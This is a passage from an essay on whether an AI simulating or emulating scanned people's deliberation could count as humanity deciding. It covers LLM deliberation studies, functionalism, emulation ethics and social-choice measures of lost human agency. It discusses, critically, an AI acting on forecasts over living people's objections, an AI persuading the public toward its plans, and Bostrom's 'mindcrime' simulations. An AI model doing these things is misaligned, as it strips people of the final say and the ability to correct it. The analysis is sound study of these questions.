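Every model's simulated debate ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real verdict. The simulated final share for continuing was 10 to 29 percentage points too low. Predicting no change from the panel's first survey would have been wrong by about two points.

The panel's opinions did change during deliberation. The share of undecided members fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Support for resuming rose from about 37% of the whole panel to about 57%, and support for halting also rose. The organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check which members changed sides or whether an agent could have predicted the changes.

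Agents reached similar results whether they debated each other or argued alone. The final shares in the two conditions differed by at most nine points, and neither condition was consistently closer to the panel. Jang and colleagues also showed agents one argument against their position and varied the label for its source. With GPT-6-sol, 18% of agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as another participant's, 75% when it had no label, and 93% when it was labelled as the agent's own from its previous turn. Agents that discount other participants' arguments this heavily are poor substitutes for members of a group.

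When Jang and colleagues asked the six models directly what the panel had recommended, all of them answered correctly, so they could recall the verdict even though their simulations of the debate produced the wrong one. Recall won't help an AI forecast a debate that hasn't happened yet. Giving the reactors fictional names to make the real outcome harder to recognise did not bring any model's result more than two points closer to the panel's.

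### Whether simulated deliberation differs in kind

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that simulated democratic deliberation differs from the real thing "not in fidelity but in kind". As evidence, Flechtner compares 1,980 runs of five language-model agents with surveys of 407 people from citizens' assemblies on the same 12 topics. The agents took the survey twice in every run, and in two thirds of the runs they discussed the topic in between. Their discussions were about as respectful and well argued as those of people in a European deliberative poll.

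However, the agents' opinions were less diverse than people's and did not converge. Flechtner measures a group's diversity by the average distance between its members' survey answers. In the human groups, this distance fell from 18.8 to 17.6. Among the agents, it started at about 6.5 and rose slightly.

Flechtner also uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people's agreement about the considerations matches their agreement about policy. For each pair of members, let r_C be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, and r_P the correlation between their rankings of the policies. With n pairs in the group,

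DRI = 1 − (2/n) Σ |r_C − r_P|

A two-person group with r_C = 0.6 and r_P = 0.2 scores 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Two people who disagree about everything to the same degree score 1, so a group can do well without reaching a consensus. Deliberation raised the index by 0.099 in the human assemblies, but by only 0.029 among agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. These agents did best on a local question about a bridge, and their index fell on contested subjects such as a policy on begging. A debate about whether to settle the stars would probably be more like the one about begging.

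These differences are real but don't establish a difference in kind. In the main runs, the agents had no instructions to represent particular people, and most groups consisted of five copies of one model, so they unsurprisingly started close together. Flechtner ran a further 60 debates with agents whose values came from clusters of real assembly members' answers. Their starting diversity was 27.7, well above the human figure. The index still did not improve, and the agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies. In the human groups, agreement on policies rose more. This pilot covered three topics and two models, and a better model might close the gap it found, whereas a difference in kind would remain however much models improved.

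Both this study and the Korean one give the AI's builders a practical reason for caution, since they can't judge a simulated debate by reading it. In a separate set of debates by Jang and colleagues, groups in which no agent changed its mind scored about as well on most measures of discussion quality as groups in which nearly half the agents did.

### What the failures are evidence of

These results are consistent with the view that predicting deliberation requires simulating it, but the studies don't rule out several other explanations. Models that don't simulate anyone's brain predict fixed opinions fairly well and changes of mind badly, as we would expect if a change of mind depended on reasoning that the models leave out.

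The models had very little information. Jang and colleagues gave their agents five facts about each person, and Wali and Tayyab gave theirs 13. Park and colleagues found that rich information about a person greatly improves predictions of fixed opinions, but none of these studies gave arguments to a model based on a person's two-hour interview and compared its change of opinion with that person's. The agents in the Korean study also read only a few sentences for each side, whereas the panel had three days with experts and moderators. Jang and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

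A further explanation is that the method itself was wrong. In the Korean study, Jang and colleagues had agents act out the debate and then counted the agents' votes. This was a crude simulation, whereas a political scientist might make a forecast based on how opinion moved in earlier polls on similar questions. That a bad simulation did worse than predicting no change may be a reason not to simulate at all, and it is no evidence that a good forecast needs a better simulation.

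Waiting for better models may not be enough, however. In tests that Jang and colleagues ran between August and October 2026, GPT-6-sol ended further from the Korean panel than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. As models get better at finding the right answer, they might even get worse at predicting people who don't find it.

The successes are equally hard to extend to the thousand scans. Park and colleagues measured people's consistency over two weeks, a period in which most opinions don't change. On 108 of 131 survey questions, their participants were more consistent than respondents in an earlier study that ran its surveys two years apart. A thousand years is about 120,000 times as long as the Korean panel's meeting. A twin that reproduces today's answers perfectly would give the AI an accurate starting point for the debate, but it might not help predict how the debate ends.

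### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

A better test would compare several ways of predicting the same changes of mind, some of which reproduce more of a person's reasoning than others. It could work like this:

1. Before a deliberative poll, researchers interview each participant for two hours and record their opinions.
2. They seal a set of forecasts of each person's final answers. One forecast assumes no change. Another comes from a statistical model trained on shifts in earlier polls. A language model gives a third immediately, and a fourth after writing out how the person would respond to each main argument. A fifth comes from a simulated discussion among all the participants' twins.
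3. After the poll, they score every forecast by the odds it gave to each answer.

If writing out the person's reasoning improved a model's forecasts of shifts but not of fixed opinions, that would be evidence that predicting a change of mind requires something like the person's reasoning. If the statistical model did just as well, that would be evidence that a change of mind can be predicted without it. The test needs a control because a model that writes more also does more computation. Researchers could have it write the same amount about a different participant's reasoning and see whether the benefit disappeared.

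Existing results only hint at whether reproducing more of the deliberative process improves predictions. For fixed opinions, Park and colleagues tried different levels of reasoning effort on 64 participants and found no difference in accuracy. For shifts in opinion, Wali and Tayyab found that step-by-step reasoning corrected the direction of Gemini's errors but left its predicted shifts nearly six times too large. Simulated discussion reduced GPT-5.1's reversals from four questions to one, but made Gemini's exaggeration much worse. These results don't show a steady gain. But the text a model writes on a person's behalf may not resemble that person's thinking much, so a lack of improvement would not prove that simulating the thinking is unnecessary.

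It would also be hard to estimate how accurate a forecast of shifts could be. Researchers can give people the same survey twice to measure how much of a twin's error comes from the person's own inconsistency. They can't repeat a deliberation in the same way, because the participants have already heard the arguments. A partial solution would be to divide participants at random into groups that hear the same arguments, then measure how much the groups' average shifts differ. This would give a limit on the accuracy to expect when forecasting a group's shift, but not an individual's.

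The most useful version would repeat the comparison with debates of different lengths. If writing out people's reasoning helped more in longer debates, the AI's builders would have some reason to distrust a forecast of 1,000 years that skipped the arguments. If the statistical model predicted about as well at every length, they would have some reason to think the AI could leave out most of the debate.

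## The view that a faithful emulation's choice is the person's own

Emulating the 1,000 people may amount to a decision, whereas even a perfect forecast of their verdict would not, because a forecast can be right about people who never consider the question. Suppose an emulated woman has the scanned woman's memories, values and habits of argument, and concludes after long thought that people should leave the stars alone. It seems natural to say that the woman has made up her mind and merely used a faster machine to do it.

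People who hold this view rely on functionalism to argue that an emulation can think at all. They also have to show that the emulation is connected to the scanned person closely enough for its decision to be that person's own.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that a computer could be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-run effects of AI, adapts it in his *Digital People FAQ*, where "digital people" means emulations. In his version, surgeons replace one of his neurons with an electronic device that responds to signals exactly as the neuron did, and he behaves as before. They replace the other neurons one by one until his skull contains only devices, then move the whole network into a computer and feed it signals directly.

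*Digital people*, a blog essay about Karnofsky's argument, lays out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that the digital Karnofsky is not conscious. Then his experience disappeared during the replacement, either suddenly or bit by bit.
2. He cannot have noticed. Noticing would have changed what he said or did, and every device sends the same signals as the neuron it replaced.
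3. So at some point he had little or no experience left, but went on describing vivid colours and pains exactly as he always had.
4. A split that complete between experience and behaviour is not believable, so the digital Karnofsky must be conscious.

The fourth step is a judgement of plausibility, since the split involves no contradiction. Some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see, but their thinking is impaired, whereas the man in the example reasons as well as ever.

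Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, doubts that the surgeons could begin the replacement. Besides switching one another on and off, neurons are affected by blood flow and by small molecules that diffuse between them, and events inside each cell regulate its genes. If the devices didn't reproduce these effects, Karnofsky would behave more and more differently as the surgeons went on, and nobody could infer that his experience had stayed the same.

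As *Digital people* points out, this is an objection to replacing neurons, not to simulating them. A programmer can include the molecules, the blood and anything else that turns out to matter. But then no gradual path leads from the living brain to the program, so the argument about fading experience no longer applies. Karnofsky's other argument doesn't need such a path. An exact digital copy of him, if asked, would insist that it was conscious, by the same reasoning he uses about himself. Karnofsky sees no rational basis for accepting that reasoning from him and rejecting it from the copy. A critic can answer that the original has evidence the copy may lack, namely his experience. The argument will therefore mostly persuade people who already think that experience consists in how the brain processes information.

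### The scanned woman and her copy

An emulation could be conscious and still be someone new, as an identical twin is. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests that this may not matter. Parfit imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and transplanting each half into the body of one of his identical brothers, with either half able to support his memories and character. If only one transplant worked, we would say the man had survived. If both worked, he could not be identical to both of the resulting people, because they are two people, and there would be no reason to favour one over the other. Yet his relation to each would be the same as his relation to a sole survivor. Parfit asked how the success of the second transplant could make the outcome a failure.

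He concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. By this he meant an overlapping chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and traits, and he thought any cause of that chain would suffice. By this standard, a faithful emulation of the woman scanned on 1 January has much the same relation to her as she would have to her earlier self after a night's sleep.

Parfit was writing about what people have reason to care about in their own futures, not about who may decide for them. A defender of emulation has to add the claim that continuity also makes decisions someone's own. Ordinary life offers some support for this claim. When the woman acts on Tuesday on a plan she made on Monday, the plan is hers because she remembers it and still holds the values behind it, and people don't consider whether her atoms are the same.

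Parfit distinguished continuity, which requires only an unbroken chain, from connectedness. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering a particular day, and comes in degrees. After 1,000 subjective years, the emulation might have very few direct links to 1 January. This isn't an objection to emulation in particular, because a living woman who reached that age would have changed as much. But it suggests that a verdict after ten years would be more clearly the scanned woman's own than one after a thousand.

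The emulation must also reach its verdict for her reasons. The definition in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires an emulation to have the same internal causes at work as the brain, at some chosen level of detail, so that it behaves as the original would "for the same underlying reasons". The report contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the language model would probably make something up, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

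Suppose the scanned woman grew up beside a river that a mine had poisoned, and has distrusted grand plans for new territory ever since. A digital twin might predict from her age and party that she would vote to leave the stars alone. In the emulation, a counterpart of the memory affects the vote, and without it she might vote the other way. If the woman is the organisation of her thoughts, as Krumm and Müller suggested about John the cook, then she is deciding wherever that organisation operates, and the emulation's reasons are hers.

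### Everyone, once each, and free to argue

This would make the emulated woman's vote her own, but would not entitle her to vote on her neighbours' behalf. The natural extension is to emulate everyone alive. If each emulated person's judgement is their own, and they combine their judgements by a procedure they accept, it is hard to say what more a decision by humanity would require. If the same eight billion people held the debate on another planet, nobody would say the decision was someone else's.

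Consistent holders of the view would require a good deal of such a process:

- **One emulation of each person.** A second copy of the same woman would give her two votes, and leaving anyone out would make the result a decision by some people about the rest.
- **No editing.** The builders could not alter anyone's values, or restart the people who reached an unwelcome conclusion.
- **The truth about their situation.** People who think they are living ordinary lives on Earth are not deciding what an AI will do with the stars.
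- **Contact and control.** Yudkowsky wanted people to have "grown up farther together", so they would need to be able to persuade, organise and change sides. They would also have to choose their own voting rules and decide when to stop.
- **The power to refuse.** A body that must return a verdict, and cannot hand the question back to the living, is closer to an instrument than to an electorate.

Some of these conditions make the emulations worse as predictors. The emulated people would know they are software, and that knowledge might lead them to a different outcome than living people debating the stars would reach. Someone who thinks the emulated people really decide can accept this, because a decision does not have to match what other people would have decided in other circumstances.

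Parfit's point about double success also applies here. Suppose the scanning destroyed every living body. The emulated people would be all that was left of humanity, and a functionalist would accept their decisions as humanity's. If the scanning harms nobody, exactly the same events take place in the computer, so the survival of the originals can hardly stop the emulated people from deciding. It may well affect whom they can decide for, however, because the originals can still be asked and the two groups will diverge.

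### Whether a mind needs a living body

The philosopher John Searle rejected the functionalist premise. He held that brains produce minds through their biology, a position he called biological naturalism. In his view, a program that reproduced the pattern of a brain's activity would not think, just as a simulated rainstorm would not make anyone wet.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth develops the idea in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. His essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* presents the case for general readers. Engineers designed computers with a sharp division between software and hardware, which brains lack. The neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. A perfect silicon substitute for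 one of these neurons would need a metabolism too, so Seth thinks the neuron-replacement argument fails at its first step.

Seth also emphasises that an algorithm remains the same algorithm whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, whereas a living brain has to work continuously to hold itself together. The AI's plan to run 1,000 years of thought in one calendar year depends on this freedom from physical time, which for Seth separates computation from life.

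Functionalists reply that some simulations do what they simulate. In *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a forum thread, one participant accepts that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but points out that a simulated calculator really adds. The question is whether minds are more like hurricanes or calculators. Weighing reasons looks a lot like calculating. Feeling pain is a harder case, which the comparison doesn't settle.

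The blog review *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* discusses an analysis by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who says that Seth needs a feature that consciousness requires and that only living things, not computers, can have. The candidates tend not to meet both requirements. Matthias Michel, also quoted in the review, says that sponges, bacteria and yeast regulate themselves in the ways Seth describes, and that people still do so under general anaesthetic. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, says that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems.

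These criticisms weaken the claim that consciousness requires life, but they do not establish functionalism, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes as the view that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. If functionalism is false, a digital emulation may well lack experience even if consciousness does not require life. For example, Ned Block's "meat hypothesis" says that consciousness may depend partly on the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations. Only about a third of the philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted functionalism, according to the review of Seth's article.

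Nobody can yet test any of this on an emulated person. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation. Researchers then had complete wiring maps of worm and fruit-fly brains, but the largest piece of human brain mapped in that detail was about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. This kind of mapping also destroys the brain, so the volunteers could not survive even one of the thousand scans. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest map so far, of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. That month, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reported in *CerebroSim* a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as a human brain has. They based its wiring on magnetic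 resonance imaging, which cannot show individual connections, so the model matches a human brain in size but does not emulate any particular person's brain. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that even a perfect wiring map would not be enough, because it omits molecular details that govern how neurons respond to one another. The data needed to work out those responses from brain images do not yet exist. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a functional digital copy of a human brain on a twenty-year horizon, though AI could shorten that by speeding up neuroscience.

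### Whether a choice needs experience

Consciousness may matter less to the argument than this dispute implies. Seth describes intelligence as mainly about doing and consciousness as mainly about being, and deciding is a kind of doing. According to the review of his article, many people who accept functionalism about other mental states do not accept it about consciousness. They could say that the emulated woman remembers, believes and decides, while doubting that she feels anything.

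In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are morally responsible for what they do when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Roughly, the mechanism must be able to recognise good reasons to act differently, and must act on such reasons in at least some circumstances. They had human beings in mind, but the same test could be applied to an emulation. If the emulated woman favours settling the stars, then learns that some of the planets already have life, takes this seriously and might change her vote because of it, she responds to reasons, unlike a program that only ever prints "leave".

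A good forecasting model would also change its output in response to the discovery about the planets, but it would use the discovery as evidence about what the woman will conclude. For the emulated woman, the discovery is a reason to leave the planets alone. Unlike the forecasting model, the emulation also processes the discovery through a mechanism organised like the woman's own.

If responding to reasons is enough, and Seth is right about consciousness, the AI could obtain a genuine decision from emulations that feel nothing. That would be convenient, since nobody could suffer in the process. But whether to settle the stars depends partly on how much happiness and suffering matter. It is at least strange to leave that judgment to deliberators who have never experienced either, even if they give the same arguments as the people they emulate. The builders would also have to be extremely confident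 that the emulations felt nothing, because the emulations would insist that they did feel.

### Models that might be people

If functionalism is true, the AI may create people unintentionally. Yudkowsky argued in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that an AI seeking accurate predictions will try ever more detailed models of the people around it. Astronomers once predicted the planets' positions with cycles, and later did much better by calculating each planet's motion from moment to moment. The model that best predicts what a woman says, including about her own experience, may likewise be detailed enough to be a person. An AI might test millions of such models and delete each one when the evidence contradicted it.

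Nick Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mindcrime". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, exposes them to various stimuli, and destroys them when it has learned enough. The AI could do this without harming anyone outside the computer.

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposes a nonperson predicate, a test that the AI applies to a model before running it. The test returns 1 for every person and may return 0 or 1 for anything else. A model that gets a 0 is therefore not a person, but one that gets a 1 may or may not be. The AI could have several such tests and run any model that gets a 0 from at least one of them.

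It is easy to write a test that is safe or one that is useful, as these simple rules show:

| When the test returns 0 ("not a person") | Is it safe? | What it lets the AI run |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | Nothing |
| Always | No | Everything, including emulations |
| When the model contains fewer than 1,000 numbers | Almost certainly | Simple statistical forecasts |
| When the model runs on a digital computer | Only if Seth is right | Everything, including emulations |

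A safe and useful test has to clear models that predict people well, and those are the models most likely to resemble people. It also has to allow for minds much simpler than ours, because nobody knows how simple a conscious mind can be. Yudkowsky argues that a model that leaves details out, as a forecast of probabilities does, might still be a mind, because its abstract parts are still present in the computation and still interact. He wrote that he had no test better than the trivial ones.

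The obstacle to writing a nonperson predicate is ignorance about minds more than any limit on what programs can check. No program can tell in every case whether another program will eventually halt, but a cautious checker can approve only programs without loops or recursion, which always halt, and answer "don't know" about the rest. A nonperson predicate could be just as cautious, but its designers don't know of a feature that rules out a mind as surely as the absence of loops and recursion rules out running for ever. In the discussion under the post, a reader asked why the AI could not find one for itself, and was told that it would first have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious.

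### What the AI would owe its deliberators

A good nonperson predicate would help an AI that needed only a forecast, but not one that needed a decision. If the test finds no people in a model of the 1,000, then on the functionalist view nobody in that model has decided anything. The memories, attachments and capacity for argument that would make the verdict human would also make the simulated deliberators people whom the AI could wrong.

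Yudkowsky observes that a highly detailed model of him might be a person without being him. Likewise, if the AI's model of the scanned woman were detailed enough to be a person but too inaccurate to be continuous with her, it could suffer as she can without having any claim to decide as her.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe ten ways in which a company might wrong an emulation called Emma. Her case is different from that of the 1,000 people, because the company builds her out of thousands of people's scans and then trains her to be a safe and useful worker. It deceives her, reshapes her values and puts her to work for nothing. A valid deliberation would have to exclude deception and reshaping anyway. But three of the other wrongs are harder to avoid:

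- **Creation.** The AI brings the deliberators into existence because it wants an answer from them, and not for their own sake.
- **Confinement.** They live inside a computer that other people control.
- **Destruction.** Switching them off when the verdict arrives may amount to killing them.

The 1,000 people's debate would take a million person-years, or about eight trillion if the AI emulated all humanity. Doubts about functionalism reduce the expected harm without removing it. Bradley and Saad consider it unreasonable, on current evidence, to assign less than a 1% chance that an emulation like Emma has interests comparable to a human being's. Even at 1%, the expected harm of the smaller run would be equivalent to 10,000 person-years of confinement.

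One reply is that the volunteers can agree to all this before the scan. Functionalists have an advantage here, because the emulated woman remembers agreeing. If psychological continuity makes the scanned woman's reasons hers, it should make the consent hers too. This avoids Bradley and Saad's objection that Emma could not have consented to the process that created her. It does not answer their point that a person who consents now may not consent later, after her mind has changed a great deal. Few people would hold a woman to an agreement she made 600 years earlier about a life she could not then imagine, so she would need a right to withdraw. In Karnofsky's sketch of a well-regulated digital society, the owner of a server must stop running anyone who asks to stop. If many deliberators used that right, only those willing to continue would decide the final verdict.

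Consent also conflicts with the requirement to include everyone. Some people would refuse, and infants cannot consent. Karnofsky's regulators at first allow only adults to make digital copies, which would exclude more than two billion people today. The AI could emulate everyone, including those who refused, or respect their refusal and accept a verdict from part of humanity.

The builders could also make the deliberators' lives good, with pleasant surroundings, meaningful work and each other's company. This would answer much of the worry about suffering, but Bradley and Saad deny that it would answer the worry about confinement, because imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however much freedom the prison allows. The comparison may be too harsh, since people on Earth cannot leave it either and do not usually regard themselves as prisoners. A place is a prison largely because someone else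 controls whether the people in it can leave, so letting the deliberators communicate with the outside and control their own surroundings would help. But a deliberator running at a thousand times normal speed would experience a wait of almost 17 hours if a living friend took one minute to answer a question.

Finally, the AI could keep the deliberators running after the verdict. Saving them to disk would take fewer resources, but Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed the backups. Karnofsky mentions temporary copies that work fast and then retire at a slower speed. At the speed of a normal brain, the 1,000 people would need only about a thousandth of the computing power they used during the debate, which a wealthy society could probably provide indefinitely. Keeping eight billion emulated people running would create a second humanity that wanted energy and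 room for more computers. The star systems could supply both, so these people would be deciding partly about their own future when they voted on what the AI should do there.

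## The view that simulated choices do not amount to humanity deciding

A critic can say that humanity has not decided anything, because nobody asked the living people. The critic can say this even if the emulations are as good as possible, with every scanned person conscious in the computer, remembering her life and arguing for her own reasons. When the AI announces on 31 December that the 1,000 emulations have voted to leave the stars alone, the people whose brains it scanned learn about the vote from the news, along with everyone else.

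### Two successors who disagree

By then, the woman scanned on 1 January has two successors, one who has lived for 12 months on Earth and one who has lived for 1,000 years in a computer. If functionalism and Parfit's account of continuity are right, each has a claim to be her, and they may well disagree about what to do with the stars.

People normally accept that a later self can overrule an earlier one. If a woman plans on Monday to sell her house, she can decide on Tuesday to keep it. Her emulation's case is different because the living woman still exists and can object, unlike her Monday self. The living woman and the emulation also lack continuity with each other. Both remember being the woman of 1 January, but the living woman remembers nothing of the emulation's 1,000 years. The emulation is more like a twin sister who returns with strong opinions after a long absence than like the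 woman's later self.

A defender of emulation can reply that deliberation is supposed to change people, and that there would be no reason to run the emulations if they had to end up agreeing with the people outside. This is a good reason to listen to the emulations, but it doesn't explain why their conclusions should override those of living people. A living person can hear the arguments that persuaded her emulation. If they don't persuade her, it is not obvious that she must defer to the emulation.

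Running the emulations twice with different random numbers may also produce different decisions, such as "leave" the first time and "settle" the second. If either run alone would have counted as humanity's decision, humanity has now made two incompatible decisions. The builders could rule in advance that only the first run counts, but its authority would then come from whoever agreed to that rule, not from anything in the run itself.

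### Whether a brain can be copied

The emulations may also differ from the scanned people from the start. Aaronson regards it as an open scientific question whether anyone could copy a brain well enough to reproduce its choices. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. The theorem is irrelevant if such fine detail never affects what people do. But if chaotic processes in the brain amplify microscopic differences until they change a decision, a scan that leaves the brain alive might never capture enough detail to reproduce the person's choices.

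With ordinary noise, the AI could still calculate the odds of each verdict. Aaronson is interested in Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody can give reliable odds. If human choices involve it, an emulated woman might closely resemble the scanned woman and still choose differently in ways that nobody could correct for.

He also describes a thought experiment that seems to help the defender. In Newcomb's paradox, a player may open either the first of two closed boxes or both. The second box always contains $1,000. The first contains $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that the player would open only that box, and is otherwise empty. Players who open only the first box end up richer, although the money is already in place when they choose. Aaronson suggests that a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to be a second copy of the player. The player could not tell which copy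 she was, so her choice might affect the contents of the box through ordinary cause and effect. He describes the two copies as "tethered together".

If the scanned woman and her emulation were linked in this way, either one's decision would be a decision for both. But the link lasts only while they face the same choice with the same information. In Newcomb's paradox, it needs to last only a few minutes. The emulated woman knows that she is in a computer, and within a day she has had conversations that the living woman never had. The thought experiment might therefore support treating a snap judgement on 1 January as the judgement of both, but it offers little support for treating a verdict from subjective year 1,000 that way.

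Aaronson does not conclude that minds can't be copied just because copying them would create puzzles, and he remains sceptical of his own physical picture. A defender of emulation can add that an emulation need not be exact. A bad night's sleep may change the living woman's brain more than a good scan would miss, and she can still make her own decisions the next day. This is a strong reply if her verdict depends on her memories and values. If it depends on microscopic accidents, a slightly inexact emulation still deliberates but may easily reach a verdict she would not have.

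### A change of mind on 3 January

Suppose the 1,000 people spend the first two days of January talking about the stars. Nobody discovers anything new, but by 3 January 900 of them have changed their minds and oppose settlement. Their emulations have already lived about five and a half years since the scan. The builders could pass on the news, and the emulations could treat it as one more opinion to consider. But the living people's change of mind would not decide the verdict, which depends on what they were like on 1 January and on what happens in the computer after that.

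People often make arrangements that continue after they change their minds, but these usually include some protection.

| Arrangement made on 1 January | If the woman changes her mind on 3 January |
|---|---|
| A will | She can rewrite it at any time before she dies, if she is still competent. |
| A binding vote | Her vote stands, but she can campaign for another vote before the result takes effect. |
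| Sending a delegate | She can send new instructions, and under many rules she can recall the delegate. |
| A scan for emulation | Her change of mind has no effect, unless the builders have added a way to stop the process. |

A will takes effect when its author can no longer speak for herself, whereas the scanned people can speak throughout the year. The scan is closer to a binding vote. A voter who regrets her choice the next morning is still bound by it, but she knew that she was voting and when the vote would close. A delegate may come to disagree with the people who sent her, as the emulations may, but those people chose to send her. A woman who lets a hospital scan her brain has not voted or appointed anyone.

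The builders could let a majority of the living people halt the process at any time before the AI acts. The emulations would then be more like delegates, and the change of mind on 3 January would count. A critic could accept this arrangement, but only because the living people would make the final decision and the emulations would just advise them.

A defender might answer that every irreversible decision ignores later changes of mind. If the living people vote on 31 December and the ships leave that night, anyone who has second thoughts on 3 January is too late. The objection is therefore about the year between the scan and the act, which faster hardware could shorten. A computer that ran about 526 million times faster than a brain would complete the 1,000 years in one minute, leaving people outside hardly any time to change their minds. This is a good answer to the 3 January case, and a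 critic would have to object instead that the AI had still not asked the living people anything.

### Which groups are decisive

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two researchers at the American policy institute RAND, have tried to measure how much control people keep when AI systems take part in decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, they describe a decision process by its decisive coalitions and propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and who belongs to the smallest ones.

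In social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, a coalition is decisive if the whole group prefers one option to another whenever every member of the coalition does. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) gives this standard definition. In a majority vote of 1,000 people, any 501 of them form a decisive coalition. Such a coalition is minimal, since it stops being decisive if one member leaves. There are about 2.7 × 10^299 of these minimal coalitions.

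Whether anyone is decisive in the case of the thousand scans depends on whose preferences we consider, and when:

- **The emulations at the end of the debate.** If they vote by majority, any 501 of them are decisive.
- **The 1,000 people on 1 January.** They are not decisive even if they are unanimous. All of them may favour settling the stars that day, and their emulations may later argue one another out of it.
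- **The living people on 31 December.** No coalition of them is decisive, not even all eight billion. If every living person wants to settle the stars and the emulations have voted to leave them alone, the AI leaves them alone.

Leaving all eight billion people powerless violates a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow considered hardly debatable, that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer. By this definition, the scanned people are deciding only if their emulations count as them. A defender can fairly say that the 1 January test is too strict, since people in any debate may change their minds before they vote, but the living people would still be powerless on 31 December.

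RAND's measures can't settle whether the emulations count as human. The emulated vote does well on the size and number of its coalitions because power is spread very widely. On membership, the result depends on whether we classify the 501 emulated voters as human or artificial. An AI that acts alone on a forecast is easier to judge because it is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, which Moon and Boudreaux identify as the end state of the loss of human agency. The same is true of an AI that runs the emulations but is free to ignore their verdict.

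The standard definition also fails to distinguish people who control an outcome from people who agree with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest. On a three-person committee that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always win. Formally he is a dictator, because the outcome always matches his preference, even though he only follows other people. An AI that spent the year persuading everyone to want what it already planned would make the living people decisive in the same sense, without giving them control over the outcome.

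Measuring people's control over an AI requires evidence about how they come to agree with it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations and how much time they have to decide. These signs are useful but ambiguous, since a public that never overrides the AI may agree with it every time or may have stopped paying attention.

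### Consent that nobody gave

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection to relying on what people would have agreed to. In the 1970s, he responded to John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice as those that people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday if anyone had asked, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court should not force him to sell it for that price on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

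An AI that acts on a forecast of people's agreement is in that buyer's position, even if the forecast is certain to be correct. Dworkin allowed that asking what people would agree to can draw attention to reasons an arrangement is fair. But then those reasons justify the arrangement, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing. If leaving the stars alone is right because it keeps options open, the AI can say so without claiming anyone's consent. Fox (2014) writes in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract* that social contract theorists have since concentrated on using hypothetical agreement to justify principles and have avoided the question of how it could bind anyone.

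Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, replies that hypothetical consent does sometimes matter in its own right. He distinguishes two things people value about autonomy. Nonalienation means that a person's life fits her deepest commitments, and sovereignty means that she has the final say. When a patient arrives at a hospital unable to speak, what she would have agreed to can matter because it helps the doctors avoid treating her in ways foreign to her values. But it can't give her the final say, because she hasn't actually agreed to anything.

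Given this distinction, an accurate forecast can help the AI avoid imposing a future that people would find alien to their values, but the AI still takes the final say away from them. In a later article, Enoch connects autonomy with how much control people have over their lives, including over major decisions, and this is one of the most important decisions humanity could face.

However, each person loses very little control if the AI skips a vote of eight billion people, because one person's chance of changing the result is close to zero. The critic therefore has to claim that humanity as a whole has a right to the final say, beyond the small shares of control that individuals have. People often make this claim about nations, but it needs its own argument.

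Emulation complicates matters because, for a functionalist, the emulated woman actually consents. But her consent is only evidence of what the living woman would have said after 1,000 years in a computer, so the living woman's own consent is still hypothetical. Similarly, Dworkin's sale would be no more valid if his twin brother had agreed to it on his behalf without asking him.

A functionalist may object that the emulation is as much the woman of 1 January as the living woman is. But if so, only one of that woman's two successors has said yes, and the other hasn't answered. A buyer who found two people with equal claims to speak for a seller would be wise to get both signatures. So even on the view most favourable to emulation, the living woman seems to keep a veto over anything irreversible.

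### Choices that nobody can look up

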